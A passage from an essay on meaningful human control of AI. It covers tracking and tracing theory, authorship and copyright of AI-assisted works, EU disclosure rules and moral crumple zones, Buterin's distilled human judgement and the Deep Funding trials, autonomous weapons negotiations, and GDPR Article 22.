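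Whether the result traces back to her depends mostly on what she did beforehand. Suppose she has tested the system on several hundred old claims, found that it does badly near rivers and arranged for a colleague to investigate claims from those areas by hand. Suppose she also accepts that she'll have to explain any mistakes in the rest. Her ten-second approval of a claim for a house on a hill is then almost a formality, because she exercised her control earlier.

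Now suppose she started last week, has heard only that the system is very accurate, and has a quota that leaves ten seconds per report. She knows that customers will blame her, but not what the system gets wrong. The engineers know about the problem with rivers but assume that somebody reads the reports. As in the case of the programmers and the commanders, nobody meets the tracing condition. Adding her signature to the report doesn't help. Whoever set the quota could fix this by learning how the system fails and accepting responsibility for the results, or by giving the manager the training and time to do so.

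The second kind of manager is probably more common, though nobody seems to have measured this. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, operators often have to decide quickly and with incomplete information.

The theory is more useful for finding faults than for measuring control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people have to decide case by case whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. Two people could agree on every fact about the insurer, including that its system handles 97% of claims correctly, and still disagree about whether the system is under meaningful human control.

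### When AI-assisted work is someone's own

In September 2026 Cao used the same theory to decide when work made with generative AI counts as a person's creation. Tracking needs some changes for this purpose because an insurer has a policy before the claim arrives, while artists often find out what they want by seeing results they don't like. A system that faithfully carried out someone's first idea could therefore be tracking a reason they would soon have dropped.

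A system's defaults can settle much of a picture without the person noticing, as in Arielli's example of the Monet-like gardens. Cao adds that personalisation can make this worse. If a system has learned that someone used to like blue, it may keep offering blue pictures. When the person accepts them, the system treats this as further evidence that they like blue. It has no information about whether they have a reason to use blue in this particular picture.

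Cao therefore replaces tracking with "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions. The examples in the table describe someone using an image generator to illustrate a poem about grief.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons form over time | The person can develop new reasons during the work | A picture of an empty room makes them think that the mourner shouldn't appear |
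| Reflective uptake | They consider the new reason and accept or reject it | They decide that an absence suits the poem better than a weeping figure |
| Effect on the work's direction | The reason changes what happens next | They drop the portraits and work on rooms |
| Ability to contest and redirect | They can refuse the system's defaults and start a direction it didn't offer | They insist on a bright, untidy kitchen when it keeps producing gloomy bedrooms |

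Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, which requires someone to understand what the AI did in the work and answer for the main choices. That person's reasons can come from teachers, fashions or the AI itself, as long as the person can question them. They don't have to put every reason into words. An artist who can say only "something is wrong here" may still be acting on a reason if they consistently reject and revise work because of it.

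The strongest objection is that people can invent reasons for their choices afterwards. Someone might regenerate a picture forty times without much thought, stop at an image of an empty chair because it looks nice, and then explain that the work was always about absence. The explanation may be excellent, and they may even believe it.

Cao's answer is the third condition, that a reason counts only if it made a difference while the work was developing. An explanation that came after the last click doesn't qualify. This seems right in principle but hard to apply. The log would show the same thirty-nine rejected pictures whether the person was looking for absence or was just bored. Cao concedes that an articulate person may explain their choices well without having controlled the process, and that an intuitive artist may have controlled it but explain it badly. Cao offers questions for creators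 to ask themselves and suggests that future research compare what creators say with their revision histories.

People would provide better evidence if they noted what is wrong with each picture before generating the next. If they wrote down a reason before the empty chair appeared, they can't have invented it to explain the chair. But many artists would hate working like this, and it would favour those who are good at describing their reasons. For now, Cao's account is more useful to someone honestly examining their own work than to anyone trying to settle a dispute. The makers of *RENO* would pass fairly easily, because they threw away much of a story they had developed with AI and could say what was wrong with it.

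Cao also cites work by Porsdam Mann and colleagues on a "credit–blame asymmetry", in which people who use AI get the full blame for bad results but only part of the credit for good ones. Some of this asymmetry seems fair, because anyone who publishes a harmful text could have prevented the harm by not publishing it, even if they couldn't have written a good text themselves. It stops being fair when the person had no realistic chance to notice the problem or no power to hold the text back.

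### Prompts and copyright

Copyright law has to decide who gets credit for a work, at least in the form of a right to stop others copying it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this question. It concludes that copyright protects what a human author expresses, even in a work that also contains AI-generated material. Copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, or material whose expression a person didn't control enough. The Office held that prompts alone don't give enough control with the technology then generally available.

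To illustrate this, the Office prompted an image generator for a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the result included what the prompt specified, but the system also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and facial expression, and added clothes under its robe and an out-of-place human hand. The Office took this as evidence that the user hadn't determined the expression in the picture.

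Revising the prompt doesn't change the Office's view. In a passage quoted in Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Office compares revision to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. On this view, accepting an output takes taste but doesn't make the user its author.

The experiments by Vafa and colleagues only partly support the dice comparison, since luck seemed to explain much, but not all, of what people gained by revising their prompts. Someone who sees that a picture is too dark and asks for more light is doing more than rolling the dice again. The Office tied its conclusion to current technology, so it could reach a different one if models come to follow prompts more closely.

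People can still get some protection in other ways. Someone who gives the system their own drawing keeps the copyright in what they drew if it remains perceptible in the output. People can also get protection by editing the output, or by selecting and arranging several outputs creatively. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) explains that a creative arrangement can qualify the whole for protection as a compilation, but applicants still have to disclaim the AI-generated elements.

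Curating AI output earns thin copyright protection under US law, as the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the Copyright Office refused to protect the comic's images, although its creator described using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office did protect the text she wrote and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. Copying the whole comic would infringe her copyright, but copying a single AI-generated picture from it probably wouldn't.

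### The courts in America and China

American courts have settled the easiest case, in which an AI system is named as a work's only author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture this way. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

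We can learn little from this about people who do use AI to express something. The Supreme Court gave no reasons, and declining a case doesn't mean endorsing the decision below. Thaler had also disclaimed any creative contribution, so the case left open how much human involvement is enough, as AI Law Wiki's *Supreme Court Denies Review Thaler v Perlmutter 2026* points out. His picture would also fail Cao's test, since nobody claimed that a person's reasons had shaped it.

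*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a much better test. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered at least 624 prompts, and according to Romano Law he told the court he had spent more than 100 hours refining them, choosing among hundreds of variations and editing the results. He argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. If so, he could satisfy Cao's conditions and still lose in court. The Office asks whether he determined the expression in the image, and good reasons for each attempt don't establish that.

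The Office has not changed its position. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that the Office wants applicants like Allen to limit their claims to their own contributions. Allen's case was still pending in the federal court in Colorado when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared on 28 May.

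A Chinese court had already accepted an argument much like Allen's. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court found that Li had made original choices through his prompts, settings and repeated adjustments, and it treated the AI as his tool. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, or about $70.

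The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office agree that an AI system can't be an author. They differ over whether someone who chooses prompts and settings has expressed anything in the resulting picture. The Beijing court gave weight to the person's intellectual effort and aesthetic choices, while the Office gives weight to what the system filled in.

But Chinese law doesn't protect every prompted image. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair, partly because their creator couldn't produce records showing how she had shaped them. She may have had good reasons for her choices, but a court needs evidence that they affected the picture. Cao's third condition has a similar problem.

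### Editorial responsibility instead of a label

Publishers face a different legal question, which is whether they have to tell readers that AI wrote something. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest has to disclose this. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is also an exception for some uses in law enforcement.)

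The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act. Its proposal would give some AI providers more time to meet a separate duty to mark their output in machine-readable form, but it would not delay the duty on publishers. In December 2025 the Commission published a first draft of a voluntary code of practice on labelling. Under that draft, publishers who rely on the exemption would keep a record of who was responsible for the text and when that person approved it.

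Under the exemption, a text counts as the publisher's own if the publisher reviews it and takes responsibility for it. Readers may not learn that AI wrote an article, but they know whom to complain to if it's wrong. This is reasonable for a newspaper whose editors check AI drafts as carefully as a junior reporter's. But it also gives a careless publisher a reason to call a ten-second glance a review, because that lets it publish without a label.

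The exemption is also easier to satisfy than the tracing condition. It requires review and somebody who holds responsibility, but the reviewer and the responsible party can be different, and the responsible party can be a company. No single person has to understand both how the system fails and that they will answer for its failures. A record of who approved each text would help find a responsible person afterwards, though it wouldn't show that they had read it. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) calls the human oversight that Article 14 requires an "institutionalized fiction". That is too harsh a description of all review, since some reviewers do catch a lot of errors, but it fits the second claims manager quite well.

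The exemption covers only text. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Publishers have to disclose deepfakes even if an editor has checked them, although the requirement is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical. If a channel like Mirage's operated in the EU, careful editing could remove the need to label an AI-written news article on its website, but the channel would still have to label a lifelike avatar of a real guest.

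### The moral crumple zone

Putting a person's name on a machine's work can also protect everybody else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

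One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel indicated only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was closed and cut back the emergency water the reactor needed. Much of the blame fell on them, and they did make a serious mistake, but they were relying on a panel that somebody else had designed.

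Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and never recovered. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over in the middle of an emergency. Investigators can correctly attribute such an accident to pilot error and still leave out much of what caused it.

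Having little control doesn't make someone blameless. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had given her the job of watching for hours while almost nothing goes wrong, which people are known to do badly.

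Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a further reason against simply declaring the nearest person responsible. Criminal law usually requires that people knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise, so holding someone responsible who lacked that control may be hard to enforce as well as unfair. They think designers have a duty to make it reasonably easy for operators to check whether a system will let them do their job.

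For the insurance company, this would mean telling the claims manager about the problem with rivers, linking each report to the plumber's letter and lowering her quota. If she could send a doubtful report back without falling behind, it would be much fairer to blame her for approving a bad one.

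## Steering many machine decisions with a few human judgements

The claims manager who has ten seconds per report could instead investigate 100 claims thoroughly and let the AI system that best matches her answers decide the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this for whole institutions in his February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would supply perhaps a few hundred bits of carefully considered information, and competing AI systems would make a very large number of decisions that fit it.

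A simpler way would be to write people's wishes into one model's instructions and let the model decide. Buterin expects many groups to do this, but he thinks it is a poor way to govern a lasting institution, because people who dislike a decision need to be able to see that the rules didn't favour anyone. His four tests for such rules are that they don't have particular people or outcomes written into them, anyone can check them, they are simple, and they don't change often.

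In his view, a large language model fails all four. Training gives it preferences about people and outcomes, nobody can fully inspect it even if its weights are public, it is enormously complicated, and its owner will want to replace it every few months. He would rather have simple rules under which any AI can compete. Competition helps less if the competitors share the same preferences, as models with similar training data may.

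### Distilled human judgement

Buterin's main example of such rules is distilled human judgement, which has five steps:

1. Someone draws up a large list of questions, perhaps a million. They might ask how much credit each contributor to a project deserves, or which comments break a website's rules.
2. A jury answers a small sample, perhaps 100, and takes as much care over each as it needs.
3. Anyone can submit answers to the whole list, using AI or any other method, without knowing which questions will count.
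4. A formula scores each list of answers by how well it matches the jury's.
5. A weighted combination of the best lists becomes the final answer to every question.

Few people could say what percentage of the credit for Ethereum a particular program deserves. The jury can instead compare two programs, A and B, and say which deserves more and how many times more. The score for a list is then:

score = sum over jury answers of (log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

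Here x_A and x_B are the shares the list gives to A and B, and r is the jury's ratio of B to A. Lower scores are better. Suppose the jury says B deserves twice as much as A. A list that gives A 0.25 and B 0.50 has that ratio and scores 0. A list that gives them equal shares scores (0 − 0.693)², or 0.48, using natural logarithms. A list that gives A 0.50 and B 0.25 scores 1.92.

Combining lists can help because their errors may cancel out. If one list splits the credit between A and B 50:50 and another splits it 20:80, both have an error score of 0.48. Averaging them gives a split of 35:65, which has an error score below 0.01.

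Squaring the errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a juror says that B deserves 999 times as much as A and a list gives B only 10 times as much, that single answer adds about 21 to the list's score, as much as 44 answers together would add if the list were wrong by a factor of two on each.

### Passing credit down a graph

Deep Funding is a project that uses this method to divide money among pieces of software that depend on one another. Buterin illustrates it with ideas instead of software, using a donor who wants to give $100 to the sources of Ethereum's philosophy. In his simulated round, 20.5% of the credit goes to the cypherpunks, a movement that promoted privacy through cryptography. They keep 40% of their share for original ideas and pass on 60% to whatever influenced them. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, use the same branch of the example, in which Swiss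 direct democracy gets 5% of what the cypherpunks pass on, or about 62 cents.

Libertarian thought influenced Ethereum through the cypherpunks and also through Bitcoin's ideas about money. To find its total share, we multiply the shares along each path and add the results:

- Through the cypherpunks: 0.205 × 0.60 × 0.173 = 0.0213
- Through Bitcoin: 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 = 0.0254

So libertarian thought gets about $4.67 of the $100. Errors also multiply along a path. If each of three shares is 50% too high, the result is more than three times what it should be.

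For software, the three kinds of question are how much each core project matters to Ethereum, how much of its value comes from its own work (its "originality"), and how to divide the rest among the programs it uses.

### A small and noisy jury

Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* announced $170,000 for open-source projects and $50,000 in prizes for the first contest, which was due to run from February to May 2025. Contestants had to assign weights to 34 core projects and more than 5,000 dependencies. People could join the jury only by nomination, invitation or application.

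The early jurors often disagreed. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), 51 jurors made 611 comparisons between December 2024 and March 2025. When exactly two jurors compared the same two core projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 89% for the dependencies, which differ more in importance. These figures come from only 60 pairs of core projects and 28 pairs of dependencies.

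Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each juror independently has the same chance of choosing it. If two jurors agree 63% of the time, each would be right about 75% of the time. A perfect list would then seem wrong about a quarter of the time when compared with one juror's choices.

A few hundred choices this noisy also carry less information than their number suggests. Ranking 45 projects takes about 186 bits. A choice between two projects by someone who is right 75% of the time carries at most about 0.19 bits, so 700 such choices carry at most about 130 bits. Jurors do better on obvious pairs and their ratios add some information, so the real total was higher, but it left little margin.

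Buterin wanted carefully considered answers, and the organisers argued over whether jurors should spend five seconds or ten minutes on each pair. The median time per pair was 2.8 minutes for core projects. The analysis found little sign that longer thinking led to better answers, and it recommends asking jurors for more judgements, made faster. The evidence is too weak to support this recommendation, because the analysis had no correct answers to check the jurors' answers against and could only estimate thinking time from the gaps between votes.

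Jurors were worse at saying how much more one project deserved. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jury, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median ratio they gave was 5, while the weights that best fit all their answers implied a median ratio of 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other jurors' answers, this rating gave Solidity about 25% of the money. The old app could not show the juror that result.

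Buterin hoped that such a system would make bribery less attractive, because one juror's answer would affect each project only slightly and in ways that were hard to calculate. In the trial, however, one juror had a large effect. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, contestant David Gasquez removed jurors one at a time from the public data and recalculated the weights. Removing one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the weights by an average of 34%, while removing any other juror changed them by about 5% or less. Most pairings (78.5%) had only one juror's answer, so there was no second opinion to balance an odd one.

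A common remedy is the Huber loss, which squares small errors but increases the penalty for large ones only linearly. With a threshold of 1, the error on the 999-fold answer would count about 17 times as much as a factor-of-two error, instead of 44 times.

The choice of formula also affects who gets paid. Gasquez's notes, *Deep Funding*, report that a trial using the Huber loss gave 30% of the weight to the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum, and that jurors found weights on that scale unreasonable. An entry that used squared errors on part of the jury's data gave the same repository 17%.

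### How well the AI matched the jury

In late 2025 the organisers completed a trial with 45 projects. Their report on the trial and the round that followed, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counts 700 comparisons and 30 contest entries, though the public dataset has 628 comparisons. The winning entry's weights determined how the money was divided.

The entry that gave the repository 17% came from a contestant called duemelin, in the same forum thread as Gasquez. It used only the jury's comparisons and looked for the weights that best fitted 374 of them. Its average squared error was still 4.22, which corresponds to missing the jury's ratios by a factor of about eight. No set of weights could have given a lower error on those comparisons, so most of the error must have come from the jurors' contradictions and exaggerations.

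Gasquez's most interesting entry didn't use the jury's data. Nine language models compared projects using web searches, and Gasquez fitted weights to their 612 answers. These weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jury's data didn't improve their score. The models may have had access to much of what the jurors knew about Ethereum. But if AI does equally well without the jury's answers, the jury mainly checks the AI and does little to steer it. That check could still be valuable, because without it nobody would have known that the models' answers were good.

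The provisional leaderboard was a poor guide to the final results. Another contestant's neural network was in the provisional top ten but earned no points in the final ranking. A team that joined about five hours before the deadline briefly reached first place with a simple fit to the available answers, which it knew was overfitted. The team complained that the organisers had promised to split each juror's answers evenly between training and two test sets, but one juror had eight answers in training and only two in testing. It didn't allege manipulation, but with so little data an uneven split could change who won.

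Prediction is easier with a long record to learn from. In *GG23*, an earlier grant round by the funding organisation Gitcoin, 11 models predicted how $1.5 million would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. The winning models relied on data such as how many people had contributed to a project and how much they had given in past rounds. The models were predicting which projects would attract money, which might not be the ones a jury would have thought most deserving.

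### Pleasing the jury

Contestants earn rewards for matching the jury, whether or not the jury is right. The judges of the trial's write-ups had trouble deciding how far contestants should go to match it. One judge criticised a contestant for trying to do better than the jurors when the purpose was to imitate them. Another said that Niemerg, who used an AI persona for each juror, was gaming the system, but the committee gave him a special $500 prize.

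A contestant can also learn what the formula rewards without learning much about the projects. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the forum thread for a later contest, collinsaondongu describes ranking 98 projects by hand and submitting increasingly unequal weights. The score improved at every step, until Solidity had about 37% of the total. The contestant thought this showed how highly the jury rated Solidity. That may be true, but a few extreme ratios could also make unequal weights score better, even if the jurors would object to the resulting payments.

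Contestants could do worse by following the software's dependency structure instead of the jury. In another entry in that thread, i-anasop tested whether the jury gave more weight to projects that many others depend on. The correlation was −0.13, which is close to no relationship for 98 projects. The jury favoured Ethereum's technical specifications and the programs that run Ethereum, which other software rarely lists as dependencies. The jury may have been right to do so, but the contest included no way to check.

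A secret sample prevents contestants from preparing only the questions that will count, but it is less effective at catching bad answers to rare kinds of question. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) says that jury checks will detect and exclude a model that systematically diverges from human judgement. But if a list of a million answers contains 1,000 bad ones, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Even if the sample includes one, the list may still win because its other answers are good.

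The sample therefore tests a contestant's general method much better than it protects any particular project. Jurors can give extra attention to high-stakes questions. Niemerg's app, for example, had jurors pick the three most valuable projects before comparing others, because those three would receive the most money. This does little to protect a small project whose work is unlike anything in the sample.

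### From a contest to a market

The organisers then moved from choosing the best list to running a prediction market. The idea resembles futarchy, a form of government the economist Robin Hanson proposed with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". People vote on a measure of success, such as national welfare, and traders bet on which policies would raise it. For each proposal, one market estimates the measure if the government adopts it, and another if it doesn't. The government adopts the proposal if the first estimate is higher, and bets on the rejected option are cancelled.

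Like futarchy, distilled human judgement separates what people want from predictions about it, but traders or contestants predict a jury's answer instead of a measured outcome. This is useful when no measure captures what people want. The disadvantage is that events can't prove the jury wrong. When a policy fails under futarchy, the measure falls and the traders who backed it lose money, but under distilled human judgement, traders who undervalue a project make a profit if the jury undervalues it too.

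Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for using a market. The contest required everyone to assign a weight to every project, while people in a market can limit their bets to projects they know about. One person could also enter the contest many times under different names, hoping that one list would win, but in a market people lose money if they are wrong. Organisers can also run a market repeatedly with less work.

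They also argue that traders can average out the noise in jurors' answers, and may even ignore the jury's bias if its identity is secret, because they don't know which way it leans. Averaging out noise is plausible, but hiding the jurors' names won't remove a bias that most potential jurors share. Traders can also study hundreds of past comparisons that the organisers have published.

Alongside the 2025 contest, the organisers ran a trial market in which traders staked more than $10,000. Of ten model builders who received subsidies, five made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that people could trade and got about $38,000 back. They describe the $6,000 difference as the cost of information, assuming that the market ended up closer to the jury's answers than its starting weights were.

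The next round, GG24, had $350,000 at stake for 98 projects and their dependencies. By the time of their update, the organisers had about 500 judgements from 50 evaluators. They planned to publish the judgements, settle the bets and set the payments when Gitcoin's following round ended.

The market makes it costly for a project to inflate its own value. Suppose a project bids its originality up to 100%, hoping to keep all its money, and the jury then says 80%. Each token it bought for a dollar pays only 80 cents, and those who bet against it profit.

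This works only if enough people bet against the project. When the organisers wrote their update, model builders had placed $1,500 in trades. One percentage point of the pool is worth $3,500, so a project could gain more from a one-point increase in its weight than the total staked by then. Gitcoin's rules allow an evaluator's judgement to replace the market's weight if the organisers suspect manipulation or prices swing widely.

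Low trading is also a problem because the market then largely keeps its starting weights, which the organisers set with the model that had won the earlier trial. Adding more money for people to trade against makes manipulation harder, but it also makes honest corrections more expensive.

### A jury of one

Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes a smaller experiment in 2026, in which 113 people traded on the percentile rating that Clément Lesaege, Kleros' technology chief, would give each of 16 films. He then watched the three films with the highest predictions, plus one chosen at random and one he chose himself.

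The market missed his ratings by an average of 32 points. ChatGPT missed by 19 when it had access to his preferences and past ratings, and by about 42 when it had only public information. Kleros says the market did best among the predictors that used public information. But guessing 50, the midpoint of the percentile scale, for all five films would have missed by only 22 points on average.

Lesaege suggested that the market's predictions were too high partly because he tends to remember and rate films he liked, so an average film ranks low among those he has rated. Choosing the films with the three highest predictions probably added to the error, since this tends to select overestimates, just as choosing the most impressive of several AI outputs favours mistakes that happen to look good. Five films are too few to show much about how accurate such markets are, but the default guess is a useful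 comparison for larger tests.

### Who chooses the jury and the questions

Someone has to choose the jury, and in Deep Funding those people had a lot of power. The organisers opened the second jury to anyone with an Ethereum name, but a committee of three decided which judgements were explained well enough to count. One member also ran the round, and the other two came from a guild whose projects were among the candidates. The organisers called the committee a stopgap, acknowledged its power and asked for suggestions.

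The organisers also decided which projects the jury would compare. The previous contest's winning model picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers removed some of these by hand. They then added Deep Funding's own repository, hoping the scheme could help pay for itself. A project that didn't make the list could not receive any money as a core project, however highly the jurors would have rated it.

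The wording of the question also matters. Deep Funding asked which project had been more valuable to Ethereum's success, but the team that complained about the data pointed out that money meant to help Ethereum grow should follow expected future contributions. An old project might deserve a lot of credit but have little use for another grant.

Recruiting jurors was harder than improving the questions. Niemerg's app had a public launch with Buterin's support, but only about 20 people completed the full set of questions. Most of the data came from personal requests, and the best came from sitting down with the software's maintainers. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply an evaluator before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would also be judging their competitors.

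The app made comparisons easier by giving jurors AI summaries of the projects, which were their favourite feature. It also showed them which project an AI model rated higher, by what ratio and why. Niemerg had based this model largely on weights by Gasquez, who competed in both contests. Jurors who followed the model would have moved their answers closer to Gasquez's predictions, and those answers would then have helped decide which contestant was most accurate. Because of automation bias, it would be safer to show the model's rating only after the juror has answered.

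In March 2026, Buterin praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and using AI in a way that preserves human agency. But according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, he thought Deep Funding suited a "stable era", because it assumes many people will agree to put money into a single mechanism.

Gasquez's notes suggest letting developers, funders and users each keep their own weights for the same graph, so that a donor could choose which set to use. People who disagree would no longer need to share a jury, but the donor would make the final decision. The *GG23* retrospective says its organisers haven't finished designing a way to stop funders from picking the list that favours their associates.

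## How laws, companies and campaigners have framed human control

Almost everyone who writes about AI policy favours human control, but they want the human to do very different things. A campaigner against autonomous weapons wants a soldier to decide on each attack, while a data protection lawyer wants people refused a loan to be able to reach a person at the bank. "Humans" can mean workers, users, firms, states or everyone alive, and a rule that gives power to one of these groups can leave another with none.

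### Deciding on each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, used it in an April 2013 paper on UK policy, which called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Some later papers credit the phrase to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose theory of tracking and tracing appeared in 2018. The phrase may be older than the Article 36 paper, but campaigners and diplomats began to share it in 2013.

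The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude cases where a person presses "fire" whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation. In 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36 that the weapon must be predictable, and that its user must have accurate information about the goal, the weapon and the surroundings, have enough time to judge and intervene, and be accountable for the result.

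The US military uses a looser phrase. A Defense Department directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement by sending a weapon to patrol an area for an hour and letting it pick the targets, and would then be "in command" but not "in the loop", as those terms were used earlier.

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible new instrument. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines how the experts describe these weapons. Under their description, a system qualifies if it can identify, select and engage a target,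 with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Because the description depends on what a system can do, it could cover a weapon whose operator approves every shot, if the weapon could work without that approval. Sari is more concerned about where such a system begins and ends. Earlier drafts counted only components that were functionally integrated with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The agreed text covers weapons and components "operating together", which could include a network where one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and the nearest launcher fires. The combination of sensors and launcher may change from one attack to the next, which would make it hard to say who is operating the system, let alone whether they understand it.

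The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that the text no longer included wording on human control. Human Rights Watch was more positive in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It thought the report understated countries' progress but was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

In October, Peru's ambassador proposed 30 days of talks over two years to produce a draft treaty by 2028, Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold also reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons that month. But the Convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States,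 Russia and other military powers stopped the conference that ended on 21 November from authorising treaty talks. The US preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

The experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and countries will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

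The humans who exercise control in this debate are soldiers and commanders, and the states that give them orders. The people the weapons might hit are the main reason for the rules, but they have no part in the control. The phrase has probably lasted because it is vague, since a government can support it without saying how much a soldier must know or how much time they must have.

### A right to a human decision

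Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if it needs to for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly agrees. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at the case.

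The word "solely" is the article's weak point. Read literally, it would let a lender avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. European regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score, but it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy.

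SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, the duty under Article 22 would have fallen on the bank that bought the score instead of on SCHUFA, even though SCHUFA could explain the score and the bank usually couldn't.

On 7 December 2023, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores.

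After this ruling, a credit agency can't rely on a lender's clerk to count as the human in the decision. The test is how much the clerk's involvement changes the outcome. But the ruling doesn't specify how much reliance on the scores is "strong", and the obvious evidence is how often a lender departs from them. Using that evidence could encourage lenders to depart from the scores for no good reason. For example, a bank would look less dependent on the scores if a clerk lent to ten out of every hundred low-scoring applicants, chosen at random, even though the clerk hadn't assessed any of them.

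The same court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result.

Article 22 is unusual among rules on human control because it gives these rights to the person subject to the automated decision. Green points out that a right to human review works only for people who know about it and can afford to pursue it, and that the decision has often already harmed them by the time they seek review.

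### Competent supervision

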